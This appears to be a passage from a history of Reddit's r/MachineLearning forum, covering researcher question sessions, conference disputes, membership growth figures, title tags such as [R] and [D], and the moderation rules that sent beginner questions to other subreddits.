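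Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, was asked whether he could build human-level AI within weeks if a genie upgraded his graphics card to one from 2050 or 2100. Karpathy said that he would not know what to do with it. His networks would train faster, but he would still lack good algorithms and carefully prepared data, "not just out there on the internet somewhere". This was a sensible answer from someone who worked with labelled images, but the language models that followed learned mostly from internet text that their developers had filtered, and much of their progress came from computing power.

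Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, followed with a question-and-answer session on 11 August 2016. Search Engine Roundtable, a site for website owners interested mainly in Google's search rankings, reported that readers could post questions in advance (*The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow*, 2016). In *The Google Brain Team* (2017), a review of the group's year, its leader Jeff Dean confirms that many of the team took part in the session on r/MachineLearning. The group later held a second session, which Google (2018) mentions in its review of 2017.

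A list of the forum's top posts of 2016, reposted by TechFeed, puts the first Google Brain session at number one. The list also includes jokes, which, like pictures, take only seconds to enjoy and upvote. One is a cartoon about linear regression from the webcomic xkcd, and another is about using a neural network for a trivial programming exercise.

In one of the two sessions, Dean said that he did not worry about an "AI apocalypse". ACS's *Why AI needs diversity* reports that he was concerned about AI safety and policy, and about the lack of diversity among AI researchers. Readers also asked about quantum computers and about the group's relationship with DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, some members of the team had started out in fields such as journalism, art history and English literature.

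Many readers mainly wanted to know how to join. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), a post on a personal blog, counts around 40 questions about education for a machine-learning career, or 5 per cent of the total. The blogger recommended the thread to anyone who had forgotten "what true yearning feels like". The post also reports that 78 per cent of the team had a doctorate, which favours LeCun's view of the PhD over the more relaxed advice from Ng and Coates.

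The laboratories had good reasons to encourage that feeling. In December 2015, according to Timelines, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Elon Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Google Brain had just chosen 27 people from more than 2,200 applicants for its first year-long training programme. Google linked to the two sessions in its review, and in the next paragraph it invited readers to apply for jobs. This doesn't make the answers false, but a team hoping to hire its audience is less likely to criticise its own methods as bluntly as Hinton criticised max-pooling.

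DeepMind's AlphaGo team, whose program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, also took questions on Reddit. A photo in chess.com's *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* shows two of the program's developers, David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, before such a session. The caption doesn't include a date or subreddit, but the session was probably on r/MachineLearning in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without any human games.

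Reddit users sometimes saw a laboratory's work before the laboratory had explained it. In June 2015 someone posted a strange picture there of an animal with extra eyes and faces, apparently made by a neural network. Later that month Google described the method, soon known as DeepDream. It starts from an ordinary image and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels, strengthening whatever patterns a trained network already faintly detects in them. A network trained on many photographs of dogs will therefore turn clouds into dogs. The leak is part of Reddit's wider history and only weak evidence about r/MachineLearning. When Corrado and Chris Olah, two of Google's deep learning researchers, took questions on Reddit later that year, Olah said he had been shocked that such a simple procedure could produce the pictures.

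### Arguments carried over from conferences

The NIPS conference gave the forum material every December. In 2016, Goodfellow was giving a tutorial on GANs there when Schmidhuber interrupted from the audience to ask how they differed from a method he had published in 1992. In that method, one part of a system tries to predict the activity of units in a network, and the network learns to make that activity unpredictable. Both methods use networks with opposed aims, though Schmidhuber's was not built to generate realistic pictures. A thread about the incident appeared on r/MachineLearning that week, so people who had not travelled to Barcelona could argue about it too. Anyone could have an opinion on whether the interruption was rude, but comparing the methods properly meant reading two technical papers published more than twenty years apart.

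On 5 December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier on making kernel methods faster. In his speech, he complained that machine learning had become "alchemy". Alchemists, he said, had discovered ways to work metal and glass, but had also believed that leeches cured disease. He argued that researchers were now building systems for healthcare and public debate out of tricks that nobody understood, and he wanted more experiments simple enough to show why a method works.

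LeCun publicly objected the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had often built things before anyone could explain them, such as the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He added that insisting on theory had once led the field to neglect neural networks for over a decade, even though they worked. Soon there was a thread about a video of the speech on r/MachineLearning.

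## Growth, title tags and moderation

r/MachineLearning had roughly 180,000 members at the end of 2017, when readers were arguing over Rahimi's speech, and about 1.5 million three years later. A few volunteers had to keep the forum readable, and they relied mostly on title tags and on sending whole categories of posts elsewhere.

### When the members joined

A subreddit's member count is the number of accounts that have joined it, usually to get its posts in their feeds. It includes people who joined years ago and never came back, and leaves out those who read or comment without joining. The private copy of the ruDALL-E thread by Rybolos, saved on 28 January 2022, shows 309 users on the forum at that moment, fewer than one for every 5,000 members. In September 2025 Reddit stopped showing member totals to ordinary visitors. According to Dexerto's *Reddit removes subscriber counts to better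 show subreddit activity*, the company said the totals had never fully reflected how much people took part.

The best membership figures for the early years come from The Hive Index, a directory of online communities. Its *About r/MachineLearning* lists how many members the forum gained each year from 2013, and adding up the gains gives an approximate total for the end of each year. Actual counts are available for some later dates. The archived front page from February 2021 shows one, and *r/MachineLearning*, a guide to the forum by the consultancy AI Expert Network, quotes another from a Reddit company filing. The most recent count is in The Hive Index's *21 Machine Learning forum communities* (2026).

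| Date | Members | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 7,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2014 | 18,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2015 | 37,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2016 | 71,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2017 | 177,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2018 | 515,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2019 | 850,000 | Sum of yearly gains |
| End of 2020 | 1.54 million | Sum of yearly gains |
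| February 2021 | 1.7 million | Archived front page |
| December 2023 | 2.8 million | Reddit filing |
| Spring 2026 | 3.1 million | The Hive Index |

The sums omit anyone who joined before 2013, so the early totals are too low. The number missing is probably small compared with the later totals, because the yearly gains add up to 3.07 million, close to the current count.

The forum grew slowly after AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, gaining only about 7,000 members in 2013. In 2020, that many joined every four days. Gains were also modest in the years of the question sessions with LeCun, Hinton and the others, at 11,000 in 2014 and 19,000 in 2015.

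Membership grew almost tenfold from 2015 to 2017, when OpenAI started and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The number of people joining tripled in 2017 and again in 2018, but more than 90% of today's members joined after 2017. The largest gain in a single year, 686,000, came in 2020, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3.

ChatGPT's effect on the subreddit's growth after its release in November 2022 is harder to measure. The Hive Index has no separate figures for 2021 and 2022, and the 1.3 million new members it lists for 2023 must cover all three years, since the total would otherwise exceed the count in Reddit's filing. That averages about 430,000 a year, well below 2020. Since 2023, fewer than 100,000 people a year have joined, even as chatbots became everyday tools.

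Public interest in machine learning can't explain this pattern by itself. The Hive Index's *r/learnmachinelearning* gives yearly member gains for a forum for learners, and they rose at different times from r/MachineLearning's. In 2019 the learners' forum gained almost three times as many members as the year before, while r/MachineLearning's gain stayed flat. In 2020 r/MachineLearning's gain doubled, while the learners' forum's rose by less than a fifth. If public interest had caused the jumps, the two forums should have grown more or less together. Reddit suggests subreddits to new accounts, so a change in its suggestions may have added many members who had no special interest in the subject. This explanation is a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the member count as a measure of enthusiasm for deep learning.

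### The four title tags

A title tag is a letter in square brackets that gives a post's type. [R], for research, goes on new papers, such as the one on StarGAN, a network that can change the hair colour or apparent age of a face in a photograph. [N], for news, suits titles such as "Google is acquiring data science community Kaggle". KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, March* (2017), which prints titles without their tags, lists that post among the five most popular of March 2017.

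[P] is for projects, usually something the poster has built, as in "ruDALL-E model is open-source [P]". [D] opens a discussion. In a January 2020 thread with a title beginning "[D] What are the current significant trends in ML", the poster asked about trends outside deep learning. The user ghosthamlet linked to the thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Current significant trends in ML that are NOT Deep Learning related?*, but nobody replied there.

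Tags help readers distinguish a new paper from somebody's opinion of it, since the two can look much the same in a long list of titles. A reader who wants only papers can skip the rest. Readers can also use the tags to judge what kind of reply is appropriate, because a weekend project doesn't need the baselines they would demand of a research paper. The saved ruDALL-E page also has the label "Project" beside the title. Reddit calls this kind of label flair, and readers can use it to search for similar posts.

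The exact date when the moderators introduced the tags is unclear, but thread addresses narrow it down. Reddit builds each address from the post's title, dropping the punctuation and joining the words with underscores, so the address of the 2020 thread begins "d_what_are_the". Nobody can edit a title after posting, so the address is good evidence of the original wording. A flair label is weaker evidence because a moderator can add one later.

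The January 2016 thread in which Goodfellow explained why GANs struggled with text has no tag in its URL, as cited in slides by Yu and colleagues. That March and April, users were still making up their own labels. One URL starts with "q", apparently for "question", another with "askreddit", and a third with a paper's arXiv number. Tags were in use by 2018, when a popular post demonstrating software that tracks body positions in video was tagged [P], according to AI Expert Network. The moderators therefore probably introduced the system between the spring of 2016 and 2018.

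KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016) excludes "subreddit meta-discussions", meaning posts about how the forum is run. This may mean that members were debating tags or other rules that month, but the exclusion could also be a general policy of the list.

Moderators often remove or relabel posts that lack a tag, according to AI Expert Network. The tag rule is one of the easiest to enforce because a program can check it. Reddit's AutoModerator tool compares each new post with conditions that moderators can write, such as whether the title contains [R], [D], [P] or [N]. The poster can submit the same text again with a tag. A person has to decide whether a question is too basic, and people disagree about it.

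### The other rules

According to its front page in February 2021, the subreddit allowed link posts to sites other than arXiv only at weekends. Link posts take seconds to submit and often not much longer to judge. In KDnuggets' ranking, the most popular post of October 2016 showed abstract and faintly obscene pictures generated with Yahoo's network for detecting nudity. It ranked above a DeepMind paper in *Nature* about a network that could write to and read from a separate memory, and that answered questions about family trees and the London Underground map.

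The weekend rule probably aimed to stop quick links from crowding out papers and discussions during the week. It exempted arXiv because preprints were central to the forum. People could still share a project on a weekday by writing a text post about it. Rybolos did this for ruDALL-E, giving the model's size and licence and linking to the code and a demonstration. Such posts took a little more work to write but were much more useful to readers. One drawback of the rule was that a good technical blog post carefully explaining a method faced the same restriction as a funny video.

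Other rules dealt with behaviour. The first, "Be nice", bans insults and personal attacks. Criticism under a pseudonym easily becomes rude, and researchers who get abuse for answering questions about their papers have little reason to come back. Moderators also restrict self-promotion, and AI Expert Network describes regular threads where people can advertise their blogs, companies and videos. A start-up gains a lot from a popular post on a forum with millions of members, so without limits advertisements could fill the front page.

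The forum also excluded beginner and career questions, mainly, it seems, because they are repetitive. Each new group of students asks which course to take first and whether a job requires a doctorate. The answers change slowly, and the people best able to give them are the most likely to tire of repeating them.

### Where the excluded posts went

A copy of the sidebar saved in January 2022 directs beginners to r/LearnMachineLearning, r/MLQuestions or Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and career questions to r/cscareerquestions. It also links to lesson plans and lists of advanced courses.

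r/MLQuestions invites beginners to bring their "stupid questions" and asks more experienced readers to answer them. A copy of the forum's page, Reddit's */r/MLQuestions*, shows 59,933 subscribers and about two dozen posts from three days in December 2024. One student had written a network to recognise handwritten digits and could not understand why its accuracy usually stuck between 30 and 50 per cent. A software engineer with eight years' experience wanted to move into machine learning. None of the posts had more than nine comments, and several had none, although the newest were only hours old. One poster had put [D] in front of a question about the cost of renting computers, so the tagging habit had spread.

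r/learnmachinelearning, which dates from 2016, is much larger, with about 690,000 members. It welcomes courses, tutorials and study advice as well as questions, and sends research back to r/MachineLearning. It has been catching up, with 126,000 new members in 2025 against 65,000 for the main forum. Some learners set up smaller forums for a single course. When Hinton's online course on neural networks ran again in October 2016, its students had r/nn4ml, where KDnuggets found some of them forming a group to do the coursework in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software.

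r/MachineLearning directs discussion of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, to r/singularity. That forum is named after the idea that machines might one day improve themselves so fast that nobody could predict what came next. The 2022 r/MachineLearning sidebar doesn't mention r/singularity, so the moderators may have added this instruction later, after chatbots made the subject popular. By 2026, r/MachineLearning's short public description consisted entirely of directions to other forums.

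### Filtering and openness

Members have often complained that growth diluted the technical discussion. When the forum had 2.6 million subscribers, one member noticed that posts suited to beginners were getting more upvotes, according to AI Expert Network.

Reddit's ranking formula shows how this could happen even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose that only a fixed number of specialists can judge a difficult paper, while any member can enjoy a striking demonstration. Membership grew about fortyfold between the end of 2016 and the end of 2023. If votes for the demonstration grow in proportion, its rank rises by log₁₀(40), or 1.6. Each unit of rank offsets 12.5 hours of a post's age, so the demonstration gains a 20-hour advantage over the paper. The real effect must be smaller, because the number of specialists also grew and many new members never vote. Tags don't correct the imbalance because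 they don't affect a post's score. Only removing posts or persuading people to vote differently changes what reaches the top.

This is a good argument for strict rules, but growth was only part of the problem. The nudity-detector pictures beat DeepMind's paper when the forum had around 70,000 members. The most popular post of March 2017 was "A Super Harsh Guide to Machine Learning", by the user thatguydr. It told beginners to read certain chapters of a statistics textbook, do all the exercises in Ng's online course in three programming languages, then "forget all of that" and read a book on deep learning. After that they should run examples and keep up with new papers on arXiv. KDnuggets admired the guide, and it got more votes than the news that Google was buying Kaggle. Many members evidently wanted material for newcomers, at least when it was well written.

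A stronger argument for openness than popularity is that simple questions can be good ones. A first-year student on r/MLQuestions asked whether a network trained to compute eˣ would learn its Taylor series, the infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … that equals eˣ for every x. Ordinarily it would not, because the network fits the curve over the range of its training examples and can be badly wrong outside it. Explaining why involves what networks learn and how well it applies to new cases, which researchers also study. The post got nine comments, the most on the page, but r/MLQuestions had about one member for every fifty on r/MachineLearning. Moving a question also helps only if people who know the answer follow it, and experts have less reason to visit a forum full of beginners.

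Outsiders' descriptions of the forum changed over these years. TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016* recommended it to veteran scientists "as well as beginners". In 2019 Analytics India Magazine described it as exclusively for research-oriented enthusiasts. Two magazine blurbs are weak evidence, but the change is what one would expect if the moderators were enforcing their rules.

The moderators were probably right to send routine questions elsewhere, because the front page had room for few posts and the learners' forum became large enough to be useful. But the work was constant and depended on very few people. AI Expert Network reports that one moderator took hundreds of actions a month, and that the most active one stepped down in mid-2023 over Reddit's new charges for access to its data. In late 2026 The Hive Index, which uses software to sort the forum's posts by theme, still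 listed requests for advice as the most common theme. It also listed "D" among the most popular topics, apparently because the software treated the discussion tag as a subject.
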